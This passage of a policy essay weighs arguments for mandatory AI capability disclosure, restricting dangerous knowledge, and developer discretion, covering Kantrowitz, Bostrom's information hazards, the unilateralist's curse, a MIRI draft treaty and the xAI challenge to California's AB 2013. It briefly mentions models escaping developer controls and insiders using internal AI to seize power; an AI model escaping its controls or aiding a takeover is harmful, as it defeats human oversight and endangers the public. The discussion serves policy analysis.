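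But customers can only punish errors they notice. They can tell when a chatbot writes bad code, but they can't easily tell whether its developer has underestimated the chance that a model will escape its controls. Most of the people at risk may not be customers, and a model used only inside the company has none. The objection is therefore stronger for ordinary product development than for safety evidence and unreleased models, which are the main concerns of people who want AI disclosure laws.

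### Molecular manufacturing after September 2001

The Foresight Institute adopted Kantrowitz's view, and its obituary of him, *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor*, says that his essay still guided its work. But Drexler, who chaired the institute, at first thought he should never reveal the technology's darker possibilities, in case he gave terrorists ideas, according to a September 2001 New York Times article that the institute reproduced in part. He changed his mind when he realised that others could think of the same abuses.

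This is a reasonable argument for discussing a danger that others will soon discover anyway, but a much weaker one for discussing a danger that might otherwise go unnoticed for 20 years, since silence would give people more time to prepare. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so it isn't yet possible to tell which kind of danger Drexler chose to discuss.

Two months after the attacks of 11 September made the question more pressing, Carroll (2001) interviewed several people associated with the institute for *Nanotech's Dark Side Debated in the Aftershock of Sept. 11*. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had done early work on encryption, compared the situation to computer security, where he thought it self-defeating to pretend that criminals won't find a hole. He thought it was too early to debate what to classify, because scientists didn't even agree that nanotechnology would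 lead to self-replicating machines. Christine Peterson, the institute's president, expected governments to regulate the research eventually. Carroll also reported that many in the industry had already seen companies stop sharing research as products came closer to sale, so competition was reducing openness well before any government did.

In *Nanotechnology*, a December letter to the institute's members, Drexler (2001) claimed that the September 11 attacks had "validated" openness as the safest strategy. His evidence was the fourth hijacked plane, whose passengers learned what had happened to the others and fought back. He wrote that, by sharing information and acting together without central direction, they had taken less than two hours to solve the problem of hijackers flying airliners into buildings.

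The letter was a fundraising appeal, and one flight can't validate a policy for nanotechnology. But the passengers did benefit from learning that hijackers were crashing planes, because it gave them a reason to act, and they didn't need to know how to hijack one. The example is a good argument for announcing that a threat exists, but it doesn't support publishing the methods behind it.

Drexler also argued for developing nanotechnology quickly, because the work would become cheaper and easier to hide as the world's technology improved. This argument is in some tension with openness, since publishing research helps make it cheaper for others to repeat. Other futurists drew the same connection between openness and safety. In IEET's *Open the Future*, Jamais Cascio recalled debating the software engineer Bill Joy, who wanted an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology from the top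 down. Cascio proposed openness instead.

### Consent, warning and power

People who favour requiring disclosure of AI advances today argue that the public has a right to know about the risks others impose on it, that people need time to prepare, and that a few insiders shouldn't control a very powerful technology in secret. They now rely less on the claim that secrecy makes organisations incompetent.

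The consent argument starts from the fact that AI developers may endanger people who have never used their products. A driver can wear a seat belt and a smoker can try to quit, but, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, individuals can't meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. Developers can't ask eight billion people for permission, so the nearest substitute is democratic decision-making, and voters can't decide sensibly about a technology without knowing what it can do.

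Disclosure alone doesn't amount to consent. A patient hasn't agreed to an operation if the surgeon describes it but will perform it even if the patient refuses. An opponent could also say that voters already delegate many such decisions to officials who see secret information, so a confidential report to a regulator would be enough. I think the best reply is that voters also have to judge those officials. If a regulator learns that a model can help people make biological weapons and does nothing, voters can't hold it responsible for a decision they don't know about.

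A more practical argument is that disclosure gives people time to prepare. Suppose a company discovers that its unreleased model can break into most hospital computer systems. If the company announced this without explaining how the attacks worked, hospitals could make backups, replace old software and rehearse working on paper, and insurers and legislators could start preparing too. They would need the warning as soon as the company found the capability, because criminals might have similar tools by the time the model was released.

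*The California Report* supports this argument with examples from the tobacco and oil industries. In 1954 tobacco companies paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty about smoking while privately funding research that reinforced the link with disease. Warning labels did not appear in the United States until 1966. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, by the report's account, while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain. The report doesn't accuse AI companies of similar motives. It also stresses that disclosure isn't enough, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when evidence was available.

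In both cases, independent scientists had reached the main conclusion without the companies' help. Doctors could study smokers, and climatologists could measure carbon dioxide. Outsiders can't run experiments on a model that exists only inside a company, so secrecy could delay a warning about AI even more. However, tobacco companies were hiding established harms, while an AI company's early test results may be wrong. A law that required an announcement after every alarming experiment would produce false alarms, and people might stop paying attention.

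Some developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* says that requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. This requirement would be much narrower than a duty to announce capabilities as they emerge.

The third argument concerns power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group could use AI systems deployed inside a company to overthrow a democratic government. Charnock and colleagues raise the milder concern that insiders could misuse highly capable models without outside oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secretly training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive work, would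 increase both the risk of losing control of it and the risk that a few people would gain too much power.

If Kantrowitz was right that secrecy makes organisations worse at their work, a secretive AI company should fall behind, and nobody need fear that it will take over a country. Kokotajlo, however, worries about a secretive company that remains extremely capable. Both can be right if AI progresses quickly, because Kantrowitz accepts that a talented new organisation can work well in secret for a few years before it decays, and that might be long enough to gain a decisive lead. If progress is slow, Kantrowitz's argument for openness weakens the argument that a secretive company could seize power.

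The argument from power is also the strongest reason to inform the public as well as the government, because officials might misuse the technology themselves. A confidential report to the president's staff offers little protection against a president who wants to use AI to stay in office. Still, *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends selective transparency with key people inside and outside the company, and confidential reports could go to legislators, courts and independent auditors. That might be enough if the recipients don't all answer to the same person. People planning a coup would probably not comply with either a public or a confidential disclosure requirement, but it would at least force them to break the law earlier and give honest employees a specific violation to report.

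### The proposal to disclose capabilities in development

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The following month they set out what they agreed on in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They objected that only AI companies and perhaps the upper levels of the American government might know about powerful systems, and they considered such secrecy incompatible with a republic.

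They mainly proposed that a company inform the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability. The company would disclose only that fact and could keep the method secret. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. They also wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, along with redacted versions of their safety cases, the arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe. Regulators wouldn't have to approve the safety cases. Finally, they proposed protecting whistleblowers. Legislators could require all four measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily.

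Parts of this have since become law in some form, but the first measure hasn't. It is the most attractive part of the proposal because it would warn the public about a capability without revealing how to reproduce it, but it would be difficult to draft. Ball and Kokotajlo would let each company's own safety plan determine what counts as a major capability. A company that wanted to stay quiet could write a plan with few thresholds, or set them very high. A duty that begins when a company "first observes" a capability also gives it a reason not to look for one. A legislature could deal with both problems by defining the capabilities itself and requiring regular tests, though it would have to keep its definitions up to date. Anonymity is also a problem because there are so few frontier developers that journalists would often guess the right one, and when they couldn't, the public wouldn't know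 whom to question.

Some advocates would go much further. The preferred option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, "total research transparency", would make nearly all frontier AI research public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. The plan's main reason is close to Kantrowitz's. If only companies and a few officials can see the research, the officials will have to rely on experts employed by the companies they are trying to regulate. Publication would let academics and rival companies find mistakes in a safety case before anyone acts on it.

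Outside evaluators already face a version of this problem. *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose writer had just spent months informing the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. An evaluator under such an arrangement can see a great deal but be unable to tell the public why it is worried.

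The plan estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency, compared with 47% if companies published only redacted reports and 14% under the tightest security. It notes that these figures don't come from security experts. The plan accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret AI projects, and because it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to limit new algorithms and can inspect each other's data centres. Without that agreement, the same policy would give new methods to developers that nobody was inspecting. Like Bohr's open world, the plan depends on other countries opening up as well, whereas a single legislature could adopt Ball and Kokotajlo's announcement rule alone.

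## The case for restricting dangerous knowledge and capabilities

Advocates of restriction point out that disclosing a dangerous capability also informs people who would like to use it. A company that announces that its model can break into hospital computers warns the hospitals, but it also tips off criminals. For most knowledge, the benefits of disclosure easily outweigh this harm. Advocates of restriction argue that they don't for a small class of knowledge, and that nobody can take such knowledge back once it is public.

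### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A skilled team that hears of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can also make others more likely to copy it.

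An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. A terrorist has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If a government panel publishes a ranked list of the country's worst weaknesses, he no longer has to search for them, even if he could have read about each one in a library.

Redaction mainly removes data hazards, so announcing a new capability without the method, as Ball and Kokotajlo propose, could still create idea and attention hazards. These hazards are greater when the capability is more surprising. Attackers would learn very little from another announcement that AI models can find flaws in software if everyone already expects them to. But if a company discovered a kind of attack that nobody had thought of, its existence might be the most useful thing an attacker could learn.

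Attention hazards also complicate California's exclusion for information that people can get elsewhere. If a model picks out the most workable of a hundred published methods for making a toxin, the exclusion arguably applies because every method is in print, but the user may have needed the model's help to choose among them.

Bostrom didn't try to weigh the hazards in his catalogue against the benefits of information, and he thought that in many cases the best response was to do nothing. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which he considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Restriction therefore works best when outsiders don't know there is anything to restrict, but that is also when they are least able to object.

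One of his military examples suggests that keeping results secret may not be enough. Suppose a country is far ahead of its enemies but can't keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation of technology. If it invents new weapons faster, its enemies will acquire them faster too, and both sides may end up with more destructive weapons but the same gap between them. The country might be safer not doing the research at all.

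### Publication cannot be undone

A government can't withdraw a finding after publishing it, so when people are unsure whether a result is dangerous, withholding it still lets the government publish it later.

Suppose a discovery about viruses would save ten lives a year through better vaccines, but there is a 1% chance that it would help someone kill 100,000 people. Publishing it would cause 1,000 deaths in expectation, while waiting a year to study the danger would lead to ten. Waiting is clearly better, provided that a year's study would settle the question and nobody else publishes first. But if the chance of misuse were one in a million, publishing would cause only 0.1 deaths in expectation, and the delay would do more harm than good. Nobody has reliable data on probabilities like these, so careful people can reach opposite conclusions about the same discovery.

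When laboratories disagree about whether a discovery is safe to publish, a single mistaken laboratory can release it. Suppose 20 well-intentioned laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one publishes.

If each of *n* laboratories has an independent probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the same 5% error rate, that chance is 23% for five laboratories and 92% for fifty. To bring the risk for a group of 20 down to 5%, each laboratory would have to cut its error rate to about 0.25%.

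*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gave the problem its name. The curse arises because the most optimistic person in a group decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know its mechanism, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong.

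In 1859, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The laboratories could share their reasoning before anyone publishes, although this might spread the information in dispute. Each could discount its own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks a painting is worth, because winning would suggest she had overestimated it. Or they could all follow a majority vote, even if they disagree with it. If 20 laboratories voted, each with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of a majority wrongly voting to publish would be about one in two billion.

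These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. Scientists who trained in the same departments and read the same journals will tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes would then be lower than 64%, and the chance of a majority getting it wrong would be far higher than one in two billion.

The same arithmetic counts against giving everyone a veto. If 20 reviewers must all approve a paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, they will block 64% of harmless papers. The curse is therefore an argument for deciding collectively, not for always erring on the side of secrecy. A national law can make the decision collective within one country, but the country most optimistic about the research can still allow publication.

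### Whether the curse has done more good than harm

The most awkward objection is historical. Galileo defied the Church, and a vote among his learned contemporaries might well have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether always following their advice would have improved matters. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its criticism on this concession.

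"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives three reasons why the past success of mavericks may not show that acting alone is safe. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Scholars in the past may also have been too deferential, so that the curse, which leads to too much unilateral action, pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Finally, humanity may have been lucky. If the benefits of scientific discoveries tend to rise and fall together, centuries of success may be a single lucky outcome rather than thousands of independent ones.

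The appeal to luck is hard to test and could be used to excuse almost any record. The point about deference is more useful because it can help identify when the historical lesson might not apply. Modern scientists win prizes for publishing first, so they probably need less encouragement to defy their colleagues than Galileo's contemporaries did. But an employee of an AI company who wants to reveal a danger faces confidentiality agreements and could lose their job, so they may be closer to Galileo's position.

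Another objection concerns who gets a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, though most people cleared to read them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a fairer vote might have included outsiders, many of whom would have supported him. Including outsiders would justify Ellsberg's leak, but it is hard to put into practice because they can't judge whether to release a document without knowing roughly what is in it.

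### Ideas, artefacts and services

Much of the argument about restriction depends on what a rule would restrict. A government could forbid scientists from publishing an idea, forbid a company from distributing an artefact, or limit who may use a service.

| What the rule restricts | Example from AI | If the rule proves too lax | If the rule proves too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | A method for training more capable models | Nobody can make readers forget it | Other scientists can't check it or build on it |
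| An artefact | A model's weights | The developer can stop distributing copies but can't recall them | Outsiders can't run or adapt the model themselves |
| Access to a service | Use of a model that runs on the developer's own computers | The developer can close accounts or add safeguards | The developer can admit more users |

The argument from irreversibility applies much more to ideas and artefacts than to services. If a company sells access to a model and finds that customers are using it to design weapons, it can cut them off the same day, though it can't undo what they have already learned. It can also start with a few trusted customers and add more as it learns about the risks, as some AI developers have done with their most capable models.

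People can evade access limits, as the law professor Glenn Reynolds noted when he considered licensing for nanotechnology. Governments restrict high explosives, but determined people make bombs from fertiliser and fuel oil, or get explosives through theft, bribery and blackmail. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) concludes that licensing might offer some benefits but that its protection would be incomplete.

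### Relinquishment and the Foresight guidelines

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wanted to go much further than licensing. In a widely read magazine essay in April 2000, he called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up developing technologies that were too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves, so a single faulty machine could become billions. He also thought that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, conspicuous factories. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons had taken enormous effort to create, but others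 could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer not creating them.

Reynolds notes that Joy was prepared to relinquish some research even if people died of diseases it might have cured. That October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, published a rebuttal, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

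The Foresight Institute was already working on such guidelines for molecular manufacturing, following a workshop in 1999. In the version Reynolds reproduces, artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers should also limit the spread of replicating systems and make them traceable. Where possible, only responsible people who have agreed to follow the guidelines should have access to the technology for developing molecular manufacturing, but anyone could have finished products that met the guidelines.

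The institute can endorse these restrictions and remain strongly committed to openness because the guidelines restrict machines and access to them, not ideas. A scientist could publish a theory of self-replication and still comply. An engineer could build a replicator for use in a factory, as long as it couldn't survive outside. Reynolds suggests making replicators depend on elements that don't occur in the natural environment, or encrypting their instructions so that any accidental change would make the instructions meaningless.

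These rules would do more to prevent accidents than attacks, since someone who wanted to release a destructive replicator would ignore them. Yet Reynolds thought abuse was the real danger. By 2003 he was less worried about "grey goo", the scenario in which runaway replicators consume the living world, because analysis had since found that it was virtually impossible to cause by accident and difficult to cause on purpose.

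### Reynolds' case against prohibition

Reynolds gave four reasons why a ban on nanotechnology would fail. The first was the difficulty of defining what to ban. If the ban covered only building molecular assemblers, researchers could legally do nearly all the work leading up to one, then finish it in secret. But a ban broad enough to cover that earlier work would also prohibit computer chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.

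Concealment would be just as hard to deal with. Nanotechnology researchers worked with computers and with microscopes that they often built themselves, so inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to look for. Scientists would also need approval for any project close to the forbidden area, which would slow honest research without stopping people who didn't apply.

He thought the biggest problem was that a ban would have to be perfect. In his view, a ban that stopped 99.999% of research would be worse than no ban if the rest took place in rogue states, because they would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else could not defend themselves.

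This last argument is overstated. A secret programme cut off from the world's scientists might take decades longer to succeed, and other countries could use the time to prepare. How much a ban helps when some people evade it depends on whether small, isolated teams can make progress and whether the ban also prevents work on defences. Reynolds is right that a ban on a whole field would probably prevent that work.

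He also opposed leaving nanotechnology to the military. He expected classified programmes to produce less reliable and more dangerous products because fewer people would be looking for faults. If the technology could cure cancer or slow ageing, Pentagon officials would control who received the treatment. He preferred modest regulation alongside civilian research, as governments had done with genetic engineering. His prediction about prohibition is untested because no government banned molecular manufacturing.

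### Classifying AI research

Some people have recently proposed similar restrictions for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the American government could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen discovers it. Under such a system, government agencies could classify particular kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties similar to those for publishing other classified information.

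The main reason to restrict knowledge is that controls on hardware may not be enough. A country can guard its uranium, but other countries can still learn nuclear physics from its journals. Similarly, a government can restrict the sale of AI chips while researchers publish methods that let people do more with fewer of them.

Mark and Scher describe a case in which scientific secrecy appears to have worked. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. The Germans might have failed anyway, but withholding even one result can stop a rival from correcting a mistake.

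In the United States, the biggest legal obstacle to restricting publication is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing in the first place, is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this for instructions that help people release a virus, but it would find this much harder for a paper on a more efficient AI training method, because the harm would depend on what other people later built with it.

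Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think courts would probably allow a licensing system for releasing weights or selling access to a model even if the First Amendment applied. American law would therefore make it hardest to restrict ideas, which are also the hardest to take back.

Classification would also face Reynolds' problem of definition, because training methods are so general. A narrow rule might miss the important discoveries, and a broad one could classify much of computer science.

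### A treaty to stop AI research

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that would prohibit some research altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban on building it would last until developers could do so safely, which might take decades.

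The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's disclosure law. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep computing hardware equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

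A limit on training alone wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would check for forbidden research partly by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers.

Reynolds' objections apply more to this plan's research ban than to its limit on operations. A large training run is harder to conceal than a homemade microscope because it takes thousands of expensive chips from a small number of manufacturers. The limit also gives inspectors a clear definition of a violation. The research ban would be harder to enforce, since a few people could develop a better algorithm on hardware the treaty lets them keep. Officials would then have to decide whether the work advanced towards superintelligence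 or only made existing software cheaper to run.

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They propose sanctions against countries that refuse to join and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

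Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, given that governments regulate nuclear power strictly to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not that their estimates are accurate. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could reasonably reject their proposed treaty, because it would sacrifice many benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and, as Scher and colleagues admit, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

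### Verifying a ban and debating a secret

Joy recognised that relinquishment would require a great deal of openness. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, often in the same buildings. He expected companies to resist showing inspectors their trade secrets, and people to object to the loss of privacy. He hoped for a new way to protect companies' intellectual property, and wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of ethics and report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

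The MIRI treaty faces the same difficulty because, like Bohr's plan for atomic weapons, it depends on inspection. It would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information. To stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, governments would have to make laboratories disclose much more about their activities, though they could limit this disclosure to inspectors.

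It is harder to see how the public could debate the restrictions. A government that published a detailed list of forbidden research topics might create an attention hazard by showing its enemies where to look. If it kept the list secret, scientists wouldn't know what they were forbidden to study, and voters couldn't tell whether officials were preventing a catastrophe or protecting a favoured company. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, quotes Kantrowitz on how insiders use secrets for personal advancement and agrees that outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical of them.

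Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by debating general rules in public and keeping only the details secret. People don't need to know how to build a self-copying machine to have an opinion on whether it should be able to copy itself in the wild. They can also discuss a limit on the size of training runs without revealing how anyone trains a model. A ban on publishing a particular algorithm is harder to debate in public, because critics can't show that the algorithm is harmless without explaining what it does. Judges and legislators with security clearances could review such a ban, but they would have to rely on experts who also have clearances, and outside scientists who could correct those experts would never see the evidence.

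## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

Some people would rather let developers decide what to publish. The general law would still apply, so a company couldn't lie to customers about its model and might have to pay for harm caused by a defective one. But it wouldn't have to tell the public about its research. Supporters expect companies to volunteer most of what customers need to know. They think forcing them to disclose the rest would reduce the reward for research and, in the United States, may violate the right to free speech.

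### Why companies disclose without a law

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may reveal almost everything about their products even if no law requires it, because customers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, sell AI models. If customers knew how reliable each model was, they would pay $100 million for A's, $50 million for B's and $30 million for C's. They know these three values but not which company has which. Each company can publish test results that prove its model's value, or say nothing, but it can't lie.

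If all three say nothing, customers will pay each of them the average, $60 million. Company A does better by publishing its results and collecting $100 million. Customers then know that the other two models are worth $50 million and $30 million, so they offer $40 million for each. Now B does better by publishing and collecting $50 million. Customers then know that C's model is worth $30 million, whether or not C publishes. Economists call this process unravelling. If it always worked, customers would learn nothing new from a disclosure mandate.

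In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway when disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps rivals. Suppose that publishing costs each company $25 million in business lost to rivals who learn from the results. A still publishes, because the $75 million it keeps is more than the $60 million it would get if all three stayed silent. B would keep only $25 million by publishing but can get $40 million by staying silent alongside C, so it stays silent, and customers can no longer tell its decent model from C's bad one. If the cost rose to $65 million, A would stay silent too.

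The same reasoning works for a large number of companies. A company publishes if its value minus the cost of disclosure, *c*, is more than customers will pay a silent company. Suppose values are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and every company worth less than *t* stays silent. The average silent company is then worth *t*/2, so that is what customers will pay. A company worth exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs $10 million, the least valuable fifth of companies stay silent, and if it costs $25 million, the least valuable half do.

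Opponents of mandates can use both results. Most companies will disclose anyway if it is cheap, and a mandate imposes the expense on them if it is not. In the three-company example, if disclosure costs $25 million, a law that forced B and C to publish would cost each of them that amount and shift $10 million in revenue from C to B. Society would lose less than the combined $50 million, because rivals would gain some of it and customers would make better choices.

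Studies of real companies don't clearly support either side. In *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, Boot and Vladimirov (2024) cite Verrecchia for the idea that disclosure erodes a company's advantage, but call the evidence for it mixed. One study they review found that companies became more profitable when they could disclose less about their costs. In another, a requirement to publish financial statements reduced innovation at small companies but increased it at large ones. Research on the compulsory publication of patent applications is also divided. Boot and Vladimirov note that some large companies, including Pfizer and IBM, voluntarily share research with outsiders, partly so that others will adopt their technology.

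The theory supports voluntary disclosure much less strongly for public safety than for product quality. Unravelling depends on what customers will pay, and a customer who wants a model to write software may not pay less because it could also help a stranger make a poison. A dangerous capability can even increase sales. A bank looking for holes in its own software might well pay more for a model with Mythos' hacking ability. Evidence that a model's safeguards fail does not attract customers in this way.

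Outsiders also have to know that a company has something to disclose before they can read its silence as bad news. If a company publishes no results on biological weapons, they can't tell whether the results were bad or the company never ran the tests. They can't conclude anything from its silence about a model they have never heard of. Companies are therefore least likely to feel pressure to disclose unreleased capabilities, which are the ones that most concern advocates of disclosure.

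### Trade secrets and the reward for research

A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it has no expiry date, and its owner doesn't have to publish anything to get it. But trade secret protection doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, and it ends permanently once the information becomes public, even if the company was required to publish it.

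The fullest statement of the developers' case comes from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which is trying to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's separate law on training data. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and how the developer cleaned it.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI's lawyers argue that businesses won't spend heavily on new products if they can't protect the methods behind them. In their example, most companies training a model on legal documents would use the courts' own websites, but one might also think of less obvious sources and get a better model. If it had to name those sources, its rivals could collect the same material without working out for themselves what was useful. Customers, by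 contrast, care how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data, the lawyers say.

How much this argument counts against a disclosure law depends on what the law makes companies disclose. A list of data sources might save a rival months of work, but a statement that a model failed a safety test wouldn't show the rival how to build one. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares even a summary of training data to an ingredient label, and points out that earlier industries also called disclosure rules an attack on trade secrets. Food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. Rashkovich works for a legal group that opposes xAI's lawsuit. The comparison is a good reason not to take companies at their word, but it doesn't prove their objection wrong, because choosing the data may be a large part of knowing how to build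 an AI model.

People who favour discretion also worry about foreign rivals. A Chinese developer can read the documents that a company posts for Californians, but has no duty to post its own if it doesn't offer its model in California. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes protecting American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries as national policy under a June 2026 executive order. This worry, too, is much stronger for methods and data than for safety results.

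xAI also argues that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can count as property. But the Court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed the government to disclose it. By that reasoning, xAI's claim should be strongest for the models it released before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, since the law reaches back to releases from January 2022. It looks weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025 knowing what the law would require.

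### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts give governments more room to regulate commercial speech, which is broadly what a business tells people about what it sells. Much of xAI's case therefore depends on how strictly the courts should examine AB 2013.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it here |
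|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The trial judge |
| Relaxed review | Broadly, that the information is factual and the duty to publish it is reasonable | California and its supporters |

xAI sued in December 2025 and asked for an order suspending the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. His reasoning appears at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical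 data. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of such information.

Bernal ruled against xAI but found "a distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that the company would eventually win on free speech. He said that further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that he accepted that training data could qualify as a trade secret but thought xAI hadn't shown that its own was uniquely sensitive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

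xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still had to comply. Even a decision against xAI would settle only whether to suspend the law for now.

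Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten laws beyond the one on training data, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. A ruling on property or vagueness grounds would probably threaten them less. Even if California won under intermediate scrutiny, companies would have a stronger basis for suing over other disclosure laws and delaying them. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the free-speech group's brief to the court, argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

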